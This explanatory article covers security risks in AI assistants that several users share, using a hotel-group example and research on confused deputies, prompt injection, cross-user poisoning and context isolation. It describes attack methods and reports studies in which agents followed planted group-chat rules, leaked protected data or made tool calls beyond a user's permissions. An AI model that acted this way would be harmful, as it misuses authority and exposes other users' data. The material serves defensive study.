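# Access risks in shared AI systems: attacks across users, privilege levels and connected models

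## How users share a model and its permissions

A shared deployment is an AI system in which one model, with its memory, tools or servers, serves several users or organisations. Company assistants, customer-service chatbots and smart-home controllers often work this way. Users rarely have equal rights, yet the model often runs with a single set of permissions broad enough for the most senior user, which someone with an ordinary account can exploit. The risk is horizontal when one user could affect, or read the data of, another user at the same privilege level, and vertical when someone could use the model to obtain data or actions reserved for a higher level. Where developers have connected a text model to models for images, audio or video, hidden data can also leak when content passes from one medium to another, which is called a cross-modal leak.

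For example, the staff of a hotel group might share one assistant built on a large language model. Ben, a receptionist at one hotel, may look up and change reservations there. Ana manages twelve hotels, including Ben's, and may also see revenue, approve refunds and set room rates. The assistant's own account in the reservation system covers every hotel in the group. A linked image model makes publicity pictures. In access control, a principal is a person, organisation or program on whose authority someone makes a request, so Ben and Ana are both principals. Each hotel is a tenant, a unit whose data the service must keep separate from that of the others. Ben's entitlement, the set of data and actions he may use, is much smaller than Ana's.

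### What the users share

The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same while Ben and Ana work, so nothing Ben types alters them. The weights do change if the operator later trains the model on users' feedback. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of threats to such systems, lists this training among the design choices that affect security. The context, all the text the model receives before it replies, differs from one request to the next. It usually opens with the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions and is not normally visible to the user. The conversation follows, with any documents the software has fetched. If several people write in one conversation, the context includes all their messages.

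The hotel assistant is an agent, a model that carries out tasks by calling tools as well as writing replies. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026), a study of attacks on the software around such models, describes how this software runs the model in a loop. In each round, the software sends the model the current context, and the response may include tool calls, which are requests to run tools such as a reservation search or an email program. The software may check permissions or ask the user for approval before it runs the tools, and it can add their results to the context for the next round. It may also save context to outside storage as "memory" and load it in later sessions, often without the user noticing. A sentence Ben typed on Monday can therefore be back in the context on Friday, and in Ana's context too if the operator keeps one memory for all users.

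Tools need credentials, the passwords or digital keys that identify an account to a database. An operator can have the assistant use the credentials of whoever is asking, or give it one account for all users. The hotel group chose a single account, which is simpler to set up, so the database receives the same account name whether Ben or Ana is using the assistant.

Users also share the servers, including the caches that store finished computations for reuse, and any other models the system uses. Moia and colleagues describe how OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 handled speech with three models: one transcribed the user's voice, the language model answered the transcript, and a third turned the answer into audio. Each time data passes from one model to the next, the system can easily lose the record of who may see it.

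Moia and colleagues say that giving each user a separate model instance may be safer but adds cost, and that small devices may not have the hardware for it. Where users do share a model, they recommend storing context separately for each user or application.

### Authentication, authorisation and least privilege

Computer scientists faced this problem long before language models, on time-sharing machines that served many people at once. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out terms and principles that security engineers still use. Authenticating means verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, while authorising means granting a user or other principal access to certain information. Ben's password authenticates him but doesn't determine which bookings he may open, so a system can identify him correctly and still get his permissions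 wrong. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the biggest complication in a shared computer was that the intruder "may be an otherwise legitimate user".

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" gives the example of an airline. A reservation agent may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent may also print the list of everyone on a flight. The airline might withhold that permission from the reservation agent for reasons such as making sure a police request for a passenger list goes to the right level of management. Both agents use the same system and data, and their permissions differ only as long as the software enforces the difference.

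Of the paper's eight design principles, least privilege is the most relevant to the hotel. Under this principle, every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error, and if someone misuses a privilege, fewer programs need an audit. Looking up a booking requires Ben to have only read access to one hotel's reservations, but the assistant's account can read and change reservations for the whole group.

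A less famous principle, least common mechanism, is to minimise the mechanisms that several users share and all depend on, because each one is a potential path for information between them. A shared assistant is such a mechanism, so the principle weighs against using one. A third principle, complete mediation, requires a check of authority on every access to every object, so the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. The hotel's database doesn't have this, because it can identify the assistant but not the member of staff behind the query.

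### Horizontal and vertical escalation

Privilege escalation means gaining access beyond what one's account allows. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in multi-user operating systems such as Unix and Linux, where a low-privilege user exploits a bug in a program or in the system's core. The escalation is horizontal if the user reaches another user's resources, and vertical if the user gains root privileges, which give control of the whole machine. Web developers use the terms in the same way. *Testing for Privilege escalation (OTG-AUTHZ-003)*, a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, defines vertical escalation as reaching the resources of more privileged accounts, and horizontal escalation as reaching those of a similarly configured account, as when one bank customer opens another's account.

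Classical privilege escalation relies largely on errors in code. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) address programming errors in privileged services, which in the worst case let a remote attacker become superuser. They propose splitting an application into parts that run with different levels of privilege, so that an error in an unprivileged part gains the attacker little. Repairing a bug closes the particular route it opened.

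Cross-user poisoning is an attack in which one user's message in a shared conversation changes what an AI agent does for others. It doesn't require a software bug, because the agent takes instructions in ordinary language. Suppose receptionists across a hotel group share one conversation with an agent, and Ben writes there that late check-out no longer carries a fee. The next morning, a receptionist at another hotel asks for a guest's bill, and the agent leaves the fee out. Ben has changed what the agent does for her, even though he has read none of the other hotel's data and has no more authority than she does.

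Horizontal risk in a shared deployment has to include this kind of steering, although the usual definitions of horizontal escalation would miss it because they focus on reaching someone else's resources. Saltzer and Schroeder's scheme can include it, because they divide violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use. They also note that an intruder can modify information without seeing it. Ben could equally have caused denial of use by leading the assistant to refuse his colleagues' requests.

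Ji and colleagues use the term more broadly still. Under their definition, an agent escalates its privileges whenever it takes an action beyond the minimum that the user's intent requires, such as sending an unneeded message to another agent or calling a tool with the wrong details filled in. This definition covers a case that the operating-system meanings miss. Suppose Ana asks for a summary of a guest's email, and the assistant issues a refund. Ana may approve refunds, so nobody has exceeded their permissions, but the refund still counts as escalation because she asked only for a summary.

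Operators seldom know T in advance, because a request such as sorting out a guest's booking has no obvious smallest set of actions. Ji and colleagues acknowledge this and leave T to an "oracle", a hypothetical judge who always knows the answer. Entitlements are a cruder measure, but an operator can write them down before users make any requests.

### The confused deputy

Suppose Ben asks for last month's revenue at a hotel where he does not work, a figure that only managers may see. The assistant queries the database from its own account, which has the right to read the figure, and shows Ben the result. Ben's login was genuine and the database applied its rules correctly, but it checked the assistant's permissions instead of Ben's.

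*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the same failure in a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run. The failure happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a file in its home directory, so the staff had given it a licence to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system let it write to the file, and the billing information was lost.

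Hardy considered several ways for the compiler to check file names, but each had a problem. The compiler could not refuse to write to all other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It could not refuse to write to its own home directory either, because someone with legitimate access might want a file in it. Banning only the billing file would leave the other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when someone added the licence. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having both the user's authority and its own, with no way to keep the two apart.

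A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate authority gets it to use that authority. Tymshare first added a command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets that let the holder use the object named on them. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of typing its name, so someone without a ticket for the billing records could not direct the compiler to them.

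Hardy's compiler had separate code for the statistics and for the debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A language model has no such place to attach authority, because it receives the system prompt, Ben's question and the text of a guest's email as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with an older attack on websites, in which a visitor types database commands into a form. Developers can stop that attack with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the visitor's input as a command, but language models have no equivalent. Developers can mark passages as data or train a model to give some instructions priority, but the model still has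 no built-in distinction between data and instructions. David C therefore describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies.

In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) define the idea by three conditions. First, the deputy holds authority over more than the current request needs and selects which part to use. Second, it selects through a process with no guarantee of correctness, so the same input may produce different choices. Third, it receives instructions and data through one channel. The third condition defeats Hardy's kind of remedy when that remedy relies on the deputy to keep its authorities separate, and the second weakens testing as a substitute. Security researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the attacker achieved the stated goal. A run of failed attacks puts a bound on that rate, as Baig and colleagues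 observe, but cannot show that the next attack will fail.

This is the reason for separating two kinds of safeguard. A behavioural control depends on the model recognising and refusing a bad request. Ordinary software enforces a structural control, so it holds whatever the model is persuaded to request. If the database limits Ben's session to his hotel, he can't get another hotel's data by rewording his question. David C likewise recommends relying more on safeguards outside the model than on keeping malicious text away from it.

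### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the system. In indirect injection, the attacker needs no account and hides the text in material that the model will read later. David C describes a job applicant who hides text in a CV instructing the recruiter's model to approve the application. Moia and colleagues describe an email that contains instructions to the assistant that will summarise it. At the hotel, Ben can attack directly. A guest can only send the hotel a letter, but if Ana's assistant reads it, the guest's text enters a session that has Ana's authority.

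In a shared deployment, one message can be both a direct and an indirect prompt injection. Ji and colleagues built a smart-home test in which an owner may open the front door and a guest may not. They placed the owner's harmless request and the guest's instruction to open the door in a single context. The guest's instruction was direct because a user supplied it, but indirect for the owner because it was someone else's text in the middle of a request. The attack remained feasible even against a model that its developers had fine-tuned to resist injection, and the researchers concluded that each user's context needs isolation.

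Ji and colleagues note that attackers can also put such text in the results that tools return, the databases from which an agent retrieves documents, and messages between agents. An untrusted agent installed from outside can also take unauthorised actions itself. David C relays a simple rule from an online exchange between the software developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Ana's assistant would then be unable to issue refunds while it read a guest's letter. The rule is restrictive in practice, since much of the assistant's usefulness lies in acting on what guests write.

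### Leaks through linked models

Confidential information can also leak through the image model. Ben asks for a poster about winter breaks. The text model writes a description for the image model and copies in a line from the system prompt that gives the lowest room rate managers may accept. The image model draws that rate in a corner of the poster. The operator's filter checks replies for confidential rates, but it searches only text, so it misses the rate in the picture.

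Controlling information after its release was already a problem in 1975. Saltzer and Schroeder mention ADEPT, an early system that tracked the secrecy level of all the data used to create a file and automatically gave the file the highest of those levels. A poster labeled with the system prompt's secrecy level would not have reached Ben. Saltzer and Schroeder added that such systems were rare and their mechanisms incomplete.

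Labels also matter when software turns pictures or speech into text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that an instruction hidden in an image should not gain authority just because a program converts it into text, and that an audio transcript or a figure caption should keep a record of its origin and trustworthiness. If a guest sends a photograph with writing in it, the assistant should treat the writing as coming from the guest. The survey lists how to make security rules survive such conversions as an open problem.

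## Mapping who can reach which data and actions

An operator needs to know what a shared assistant connects to before judging whether it is safe. An access map lists the principals, the data stores, the tools and their credentials, the state that users share (such as saved memory and caches), and the links that carry one model's output to another. For each link, the operator notes whose authority a request uses and who can put text into it.

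In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) start from a map of this kind for a hospital assistant. It covers a web application, the platform that holds patient records, an orchestrator that plans tasks and calls tools, outside services such as translators, and the language model. They mark eight security boundaries across these components and treat every data flow that crosses one as a possible attack route.

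Part of the map for the hotel group, which has 40 hotels, might look like this:

| Link | Authority the request uses | Who can put text into it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff chat with the assistant | The signed-in member of staff | Everyone in the conversation |
| Queries to the reservation database | The assistant's account, covering all 40 hotels | Anyone whose text is in the context |
| Booking records that come back | The assistant's account | Guests, through special requests, and staff who edit bookings |
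| Letters and emails from guests | None | Anyone who can write to a hotel |
| Refund tool | The assistant's account | Anyone whose text is in the context |
| Saved memory | The assistant's account | Staff and guests whose words the software has saved |
| Descriptions sent to the image model | The operator's account with the image service | Anyone whose text is in the context |

The dangerous links are those where an assistant with broad authority reads text from people who lack that authority. For example, a guest isn't authorized to issue refunds, but the assistant may have a guest's letter in its context when it calls the refund tool.

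The map should record what each link permits, however unlikely the model is to misuse it. Baig and colleagues take this approach in their threat model, assuming that the attacker completely controls which tools the agent calls and what it puts in each call. An operator who makes the same assumption doesn't have to redraw the map whenever a new model is better or worse at resisting injection.

### Three starting points for an attacker

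An attacker with an ordinary account, such as Ben, can message the assistant directly, read its replies and try again when an attempt fails. The attacker Baig and colleagues describe can also send hand-crafted requests to the tool server, bypassing the assistant. The limits on Ben's permissions offer little protection if the assistant queries the database through its own account.

Someone who has stolen Ana's account can get the bookings of all twelve of her hotels without deceiving the model, even if the database enforces her limits perfectly. Nagaraja and Bahsi list several ways to get this kind of access, including phishing, malware on a user's computer and theft of the token that keeps a user signed in. An attacker might also find an exposed API key (a credential that programs use) and send prompts straight to the server. Moia and colleagues point out that thieves also target developers'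 credentials, which can give access to the training data and the source code.

An attacker with no account can only place text where the model will read it, such as in a letter, a web page or a knowledge base. This attacker usually can't see the reply or choose whose session the text enters. To steal data, the attacker also needs a way to get it out, so the map should mark every tool that can send content outside the company.

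The three cases need different safeguards. Stronger login checks make Ana's account harder to steal, but they don't stop Ben, who signs in with his own password, or a guest who never signs in. Limiting the assistant to the permissions of the person using it would stop Ben from exceeding his own permissions, but a thief with Ana's account would still have all of her access.

Baig and colleagues exclude attackers who have the database password or can run code on the server. These attackers can bypass the assistant, and protecting against them is a matter of ordinary server security.

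### Permissions as a graph

A table is easy to read, but a program can check permissions more easily if they have a formal definition. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, describe them as a graph:

G = (S, R), where R ⊆ S × S

S is the set of sources, which includes users, tools, files, databases and the agent itself. R is a set of ordered pairs (s₁, s₂), where source s₁ has permission to access or influence source s₂. For example, R contains (user A, user A's calendar) but not (user A, user B's calendar).

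A confused deputy attack occurs when the agent accesses a target for a user and both of these statements are true:

(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R

In words, the agent may access the resource, but the user who asked may not.

Siu and colleagues give the example of a signed-in employee who asks an agent to show all salaries. The employee has no permission to open the human resources (HR) database, so the pair (employee, HR database) is not in R. The agent does administrative work there, so (agent, HR database) is in R. If the agent runs the query, it is a confused deputy. If a payroll manager with access to the database made the same request, (payroll manager, HR database) would be in R and the query would be legitimate.

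Siu and colleagues classify the salary case as a failure of "source authorization", the requirement that an agent act only on instructions from authorised sources. However, their formal test for this requirement checks only whether the source has authenticated, and the employee has. A program that applied only that test would allow the query, so an operator should check the confused-deputy condition separately.

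The operator can do this before anyone attacks, because the condition depends only on R. Ben may open one hotel's bookings and the assistant may open all 40, so the assistant could wrongly show him bookings from the other 39. For Ana, the number is 28. If the assistant used the credentials of whoever was asking, both numbers would fall to zero.

The graph can also describe horizontal risk. In another of the paper's examples, a cooking assistant stores user A's grocery budget and mentions it to user B in a later session. R contains no pair that lets this information pass to user B, so the reply is a violation even though neither user has higher privileges than the other.

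The framework has two limitations for a shared deployment. R represents access and influence as one kind of permission, but a guest whose letter influences the assistant may have no access to anything, so the hotel's table has separate columns for authority and text. The framework also assumes that one agent acts for one authenticated user, and Siu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully cover agents with several principals. When Ben's message about late check-out changes a bill at another hotel, the confused-deputy condition doesn't flag the change, because the colleague who asked for the bill is allowed to see it.

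### Calculating reach

Reach is all the data in the entitlement under which the agent acts. Baig and colleagues write E(p) for the set of tenants that principal p may use, and Rows(t) for the records of tenant t:

Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), taken over every t in E(p)

The symbol ⋃ means the union of the tenants' records, which counts each record once. Here p has to be the principal whose authority the database checks, who might not be the person typing.

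Suppose each of the 40 hotels has 5,000 bookings, and no booking belongs to two hotels. Ana asks for a list of cancellations at one of her hotels, a task that needs at most 5,000 records. If the assistant uses Ana's credentials, it can reach 12 × 5,000 = 60,000 records. If it uses a service account for the whole group, it can reach 40 × 5,000 = 200,000. A single successful injection could expose 12 times as many records as the task needs with Ana's credentials, and 40 times as many with the service account. The assistant can also reach all 200,000 records through the service account when Ben makes a request, although he is entitled to only 5,000.

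Using Ana's credentials instead of the service account would prevent her requests from reaching 140,000 records. To cut the remaining 60,000 to 5,000, the operator would have to limit the session to the hotel Ana is working on. Checking that Ana may see the hotel the model names in a tool call wouldn't reduce the number, because she may see all twelve.

In the hotel-management system that Baig and colleagues studied, most principals could access only a few tenants, but operators with a portfolio of properties could access many more. An average would hide these few principals, so the map should individually list those with access to the most tenants.

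The formula covers only reading. An operator should count changes separately, because an account that can cancel 5,000 bookings may do more harm than one that can read 60,000. Records also differ in sensitivity. *Bounded Agents* (2026) deals with this by giving each resource a weight from 0 to 1 and each agent a limited budget. An agent may use a resource only if it has permission and enough budget left to cover the resource's weight. If a list of room types had a weight of 0.01 and the guests' passport numbers 0.6, an agent with a budget of 0.5 could open the list but not the passport numbers. How well this works depends on how well the operator chooses the weights.

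### Risk scores

A large map will probably contain more dangerous links than the operator can fix at once. Reach measures how much an attacker could get but not how difficult the attack would be, so risk scores are meant to combine the two.

DREAD, a method from conventional software security, rates a threat from 0 to 10 on each of five factors and averages the scores. The factors are damage, reproducibility (how easily an attacker can repeat the attack), exploitability (how little effort or skill the attack takes), affected users, and discoverability (how easily an attacker can find the weakness).

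*Securing Educational LLMs* (2025) applies DREAD to 50 attacks on language models in education. It rates four as critical, 32 as high and none as low, so the scores don't narrow the list much. Averaging can also hide serious damage. Direct prompt injection scores 9 overall with a damage rating of 5, while an attack on access control scores 7 with a damage rating of 10. Someone addressing the attacks in order of score would deal with injection first, although in a shared deployment the access controls largely determine how much harm an injection can do.

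The paper acknowledges that the ratings are subjective and that other experts would probably give different ones. Its ransomware example shows how one guess can affect the average. Ransomware averages 7, but its reproducibility rating might rise from 5 to 10 because attackers who rent ready-made software could repeat the attack more easily. The paper gives the new average as 9.5, which would make the threat critical, but its own ratings would average 8, which is still in the high band.

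Raters may also interpret the same factor differently. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, scored 56 attacks with DREAD and three other methods. They used three language models as raters and checked their reasoning. GPT-4o rated one attack 8 for discoverability because it interpreted the term as how well researchers knew of the threat. It lowered the rating to 5 after a correction. The three models rated the damage from another attack 5, 6 and 8 without any such misunderstanding.

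Mansour Bahar and Wazan found that scores varied little between attacks, and concluded that many of the factors don't suit attacks on language models. They also noticed that the models acting as raters repeated the same values for different attacks, which may partly explain the small variation.

Scores also depend on the method. Moia and colleagues rated the same threats with CVSS, the standard system for published software vulnerabilities, and with OWASP's risk rating method. Six threats rated critical under OWASP's method, but none did under CVSS. OWASP has since released version 0.8 of AIVSS, a scoring system designed for agents, and expects to keep revising it.

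Nagaraja and Bahsi preferred CVSS to DREAD because they could borrow the public scores of comparable vulnerabilities. They rate the whole path of an attack, using the score of the easiest route when the attacker has a choice and the score of the hardest step when the attack needs several.

The analysis of prompt injection in the hospital assistant covered five ways to gain control of what the model receives. Their scores for ease of attack ranged from 2.07 to 3.89, the highest value the formula allows. Multi-factor login lowered the score for a hijacked account from 2.84 to 1.23. That change alone would leave the score for the whole path at 3.89, because an attacker could still put malware on a user's computer. Scoring paths can show when a safeguard leaves an easier route open, but the scores depend on a judgement that the borrowed vulnerability is similar enough.

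Ranking links first by reach avoids some of this guesswork, because the operator can count 200,000 records without estimating the chance of an attack. Scores can then help order links with similar reach, as long as the operator writes down the assumption behind each likelihood.

### What maps leave out

Operators can easily overlook links that no user asked for, such as those created by saved memory. Siu and colleagues describe an agent that sees an administrator's credentials while debugging a program on day one and uses them for an unrelated task on day five. A map of the tools and permissions assigned to the second task would not include those credentials. Saved memory can also mislead the agent about who has access. In another example, a malicious document leads the agent to save a note that a user called Alice has temporary administrator rights, and the agent later acts on it.

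Caches belong on the map for a similar reason. Nagaraja and Bahsi warn that if users share a cache and the software doesn't check whose response it is returning, one user may receive an answer meant for another. Reused database connections can cause the same kind of leak. Baig and colleagues explain that a connection may still carry the previous user's permissions, so even a correctly written query can return the wrong tenant's data.

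An access map that shows a database as a single box can miss links between its tables. In the system that Baig and colleagues examined, hotels shared a guest registry, so a booking at one hotel could point to a guest record that another hotel had created. In the worst case they measured, 15.72% of rows had this kind of link across tenants. A query restricted to one hotel's bookings could therefore return names and contact details from another hotel's records, and a map based on bookings alone would omit them.

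The audit log missed them too, because at first it recorded only the main table in each query. Logs need their own entry on the map, since they may hold copies of prompts and replies that support staff can read. They may also fail to show who was responsible, because all requests reach the hotel's database under the assistant's account. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) lists such accountability gaps and privilege escalation among the risks of AI agents.

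Linked models are easy to miss because users see only one assistant. In the hospital system, an attacker who tampered with the translation service could put instructions into the text it returned to the language model. In the hotel system, data moves the other way, from the assistant's context through the image model into a picture. The map needs an entry for each direction, listing who can write to the sending model and who can see the receiving model's output.

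## Keeping one user's instructions out of another user's tasks

A permission check would not catch Ben's message about free late check-out, because he and his colleague both stayed within their permissions. *MURMUR* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) named this kind of attack cross-user poisoning and measured how often it works.

The attack begins when Ben posts a message that sets a rule for later requests, and the agent agrees to it as it would to any instruction from staff. The message and the agent's reply stay in the conversation, and the software sends both to the model with each new request, even after Ben has logged off. When a colleague later asks for something the rule covers, the agent applies the rule to her task. In Patlan and colleagues' example, an attacker in a group tells the agent to put a certain link in all reminders, and another member later finds the link in her reminder.

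One user's instructions can affect another user's task even if nobody intends harm. Ben's hotel may be running a promotion, for example, and he may have forgotten to say that the free check-out applied only there. A rule can also outlast the conversation if the software saves it to long-term memory. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) describes how a third-party app can plant instructions that change the requests the model sends to another app in the same chat.

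### Why defences against injected text don't fit

Many defences against indirect prompt injection mark text from outside sources as data that the model should not obey. In a group conversation, however, a colleague's message can be an instruction, so an agent that treated every colleague's message as data could not work for any of them.

The software has to check who wrote a rule and whose requests it may govern, because the wording alone doesn't show whether the rule is authorised. "Late check-out is free this week" is a legitimate policy if Ana writes it for her twelve hotels, but an unauthorised change if Ben writes it. Even Ana's version should not affect the group's other 28 hotels.

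Models are trained to distinguish a few roles, mainly the system, the user and the assistant. Patlan and colleagues argue that they therefore treat the history of a group chat as if it came from one user. A name at the start of a message does not prove who sent it, because another member could type the same text. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants built for one person, reports that these assistants may follow the person with less authority or settle conflicting requests inconsistently.

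### The MURMUR experiments

Patlan and colleagues assume that some members of a group are attackers and the rest are benign. The attackers use the agent through its normal interface, within the usual limits on message length and frequency. They can send a fixed number of messages but can't edit or delete the conversation history, and they have no access to the model's internals.

An attack succeeds if, at some later turn t′, the agent is serving a benign user and this condition holds:

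S_mal ⪯ Π_A(W_t′)

W_t′ is the record of the agent's tool calls and their results at that turn, and Π_A extracts the calls from that record. S_mal is the sequence of calls the attacker wanted, and ⪯ means that the agent's calls match this sequence. The definition counts only actions, so an agent that agrees to a malicious rule but never acts on it does not fail the test.

The researchers built three environments from existing single-user benchmarks: an airline's customer service, the messaging service Slack, and an office workspace with email, calendars and files. For the airline, they split each task between people. For example, a customer might ask how many suitcases she may bring, while only her travel companion knows the confirmation number. In the other two, they kept the original tasks and gave each one to a simulated user. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the benign users' messages. Each simulated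 user saw only the messages about their own task, but the agent saw everything.

The airline environment had 50 tasks and 3 attacks, the workspace environment had 40 tasks and 6 attacks, and the Slack environment had 21 tasks and 5 attacks, for a total of 111 tasks and 14 attacks. Pairing each attack with every task in its environment gives 495 combinations.

The main measurement used one attack and one benign task per session. The researchers repeated it with a filter from the security company ProtectAI, which screens incoming messages for prompt injection. These are the attack success rates, averaged over the three environments:

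| Model | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.9% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.4% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 51.0% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 18.8% | 6.8% |

The filter removed between a third and two-fifths of the successful attacks on the three larger models. Patlan and colleagues did not run several other detectors because they expected these to flag too many ordinary requests in a group where people constantly give instructions. That is plausible, but they didn't measure it. The smallest model was the hardest to poison, perhaps because it is worse at carrying out any instruction that spans several tasks.

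To study persistence, the researchers ran one attack alongside five benign tasks. The attack changed at least one task in about 59% of Slack sessions, 61% of airline sessions and 86% of workspace sessions. They then calculated how far the successful attacks spread:

APR_i = |S≥i| / |S≥1|

S≥i is the set of sessions in which the attack affected at least i tasks, so APR₄ is the share of successful attacks that affected four or more of the five tasks. Most successful attacks did. This is partly because the researchers worded the rule to cover all users and all later tasks, and a rule about one kind of booking would have spread less.

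Patlan and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 without an attacker. Its success rate held up with three or four tasks in progress but fell with five, when it also needed more tool calls per task. They suggest that the model was mixing up the histories of different tasks, and that a planted rule spreads for the same reason.

### Poisoning compared with ordinary injection

The researchers also compared cross-user poisoning with standard indirect prompt injection, using the same attack goals in the workspace and Slack environments. Against Claude Sonnet 4, injection succeeded in 0% of workspace runs and 1% of Slack runs, while poisoning succeeded in 77% and 98%. Against GPT-4.1, injection succeeded in 0% and 1.9%, and poisoning in 45% and 82%. Neither attack succeeded in more than 6% of runs against GPT-4.1-nano in either environment.

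The gap is large, but the two attacks differed in more than how the text reached the model. The injections came from AgentDojo, a public benchmark from 2024, so developers had time to train their models against them, while the poisoning messages were new. Patlan and colleagues call such messages "ordinary-looking", but the ones in their tests imitated notices from a system administrator. Some of the poisoning attack's success may therefore come from the false claim of authority, and software that blocked such claims might have lowered the success rates.

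The attack also worked on two real products, which the researchers tested with their own accounts. Continua, an assistant for group chats, put an attacker's link into another user's reminder. ElizaOS, a framework for agents that can handle cryptocurrency, sent a user's transfer on a test network to the attacker's account. In one case, the attack worked even though the attacker had written on Discord and the victim made the request on X, because the agent kept one memory for both. These cases show that the attack is possible outside a simulation, but two products are too few to show how common the weakness is.

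### Newer models and agents

The four models in those experiments date from 2025 or earlier and are now outdated. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested five later models, including GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran in OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own machine and connect to their chat and email accounts. An attacker in a WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack group chat asked the agent to carry out one of five harmful goals, such as forwarding a summary of the owner's inbox or sending cryptocurrency. All 15 group-chat attacks succeeded on every model. Attacks sent by email with the same goals succeeded in 2% to 20% of cases.

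Most of the group messages were plain requests that didn't imitate an administrator, so the attack doesn't depend on that disguise. Zhao and colleagues found a likely cause in OpenClaw's code. The software stored every group member's messages under the "user" role, the same role it used for the owner, but stored the text of emails and files as tool results. The model could therefore tell the owner's request from an email, but not reliably from a stranger's message in the group. OpenClaw used a separate mechanism to restrict some tools to the owner, but it didn't prevent the attacks.

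The attackers asked for immediate action. The results show that an agent will obey the wrong person, but not whether a rule stays in the conversation and changes someone else's task later. The tests also included only 15 group-chat cases per model, with a default setting that let anyone in the group address the agent.

In *CoSec*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing delayed rules. They placed agents among several users and communities and planted false, outdated or overly broad permissions in the agents' saved context. Across 13 combinations of model and agent software, the agents disclosed protected information in an average of 61.7% of these cases. This leak rate isn't directly comparable to MURMUR's rates, which measure changed actions. An operator can't rely on a result for the model alone, because the surrounding software can change the leak rate substantially. Across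 all the attacks in the benchmark, Gemini 3.5 Flash leaked information in 52.9% of cases in OpenClaw and 76.9% in Hermes, another agent system.

Agents also confuse users when nobody is attacking. *μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents that served several simulated people at once, including four agents that could call tools. Depending on the agent, between 21.8% and 71.8% of sessions with tools included at least one call made under the wrong person's name or beyond that person's permissions. In a restaurant scenario, a guest called Cameron asked how many people a reservation was for. Cameron had no permission to open the reservation, but instead of refusing, the agent looked up the answer under the name of another guest, Avery. The tool allowed the call because it accepted whatever name the agent supplied.

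Such errors are easy to miss because the task may still end correctly. The best agent completed 65.4% of the sessions with tools, but it completed only 52.5% without making an unauthorised call. For the four agents with tools, success rates were also 20% to 29% lower, in relative terms, in groups of four to seven people than in groups of two or three.

### Separate conversations

The simplest safeguard is to give each user a separate conversation. One user's instructions then never enter another user's context, however persuasive they are. This is a structural control as long as ordinary software chooses which history to load and the conversations share no memory.

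By default, OpenClaw puts everyone's direct messages into one session, according to its *Access control and allowlists*. This suits a single owner who writes from several devices, but when several people write to the agent, they share a conversation and may not know it. Operators can change a setting to give each sender a separate session. OpenClaw warns that this separates only the messages, and advises operators to run separate gateways, the server programs behind the agent, for users who may attack each other.

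Separate conversations also prevent useful cooperation. The airline customer and her companion could no longer combine what they know unless one of them passed it on. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) sets out a compromise in which each user has a private session and the agent decides what to copy into a shared context. Ordinary remarks then stay private, but the safeguard depends partly on the agent's behaviour, because an attacker could persuade it to copy a malicious rule.

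OpenAI kept ChatGPT's group chats separate from members' private chats and didn't use members' personal memory in them. This would keep a poisoned group chat from affecting a member's private work, but the members of the group still shared one context. OpenAI announced in *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* that it would begin winding the feature down on 9 July 2026.

### A context for each task group

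Patlan and colleagues tested a defence in which people working on the same task share a context that excludes everyone else. When a user first wrote to the agent, a small model, GPT-4o-mini, decided whether the message belonged to an existing task or started a new one. From then on, the agent saw only the conversation history and tool results of that user's group.

| Environment | Attack success with grouping | Task success without grouping | Task success with grouping |
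|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 0% | 81.3% | 66.7% |
| Workspace | 0% | 72.0% | 75.1% |
| Airline | 0% | 46.7% | 44.1% |

No attack succeeded, but task success on Slack fell by 14.6 percentage points. Patlan and colleagues attribute the losses to sorting errors, which can block messages that users need. Slack had only 21 tasks, so the drop amounts to about three tasks and the size of the loss is uncertain. The changes in the other two environments amount to about one task each and may be due to chance.

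The zero result calls for more caution because the attackers in this test did not try to join their victims' groups, and the defence does nothing against an attacker who is already in the victim's group. The small model sorts users by what they write, so an attacker could describe a victim's task to join the victim's group, or open several accounts to reach several groups. Loading only one group's history is a structural control that still depends on a model to assign users to groups.

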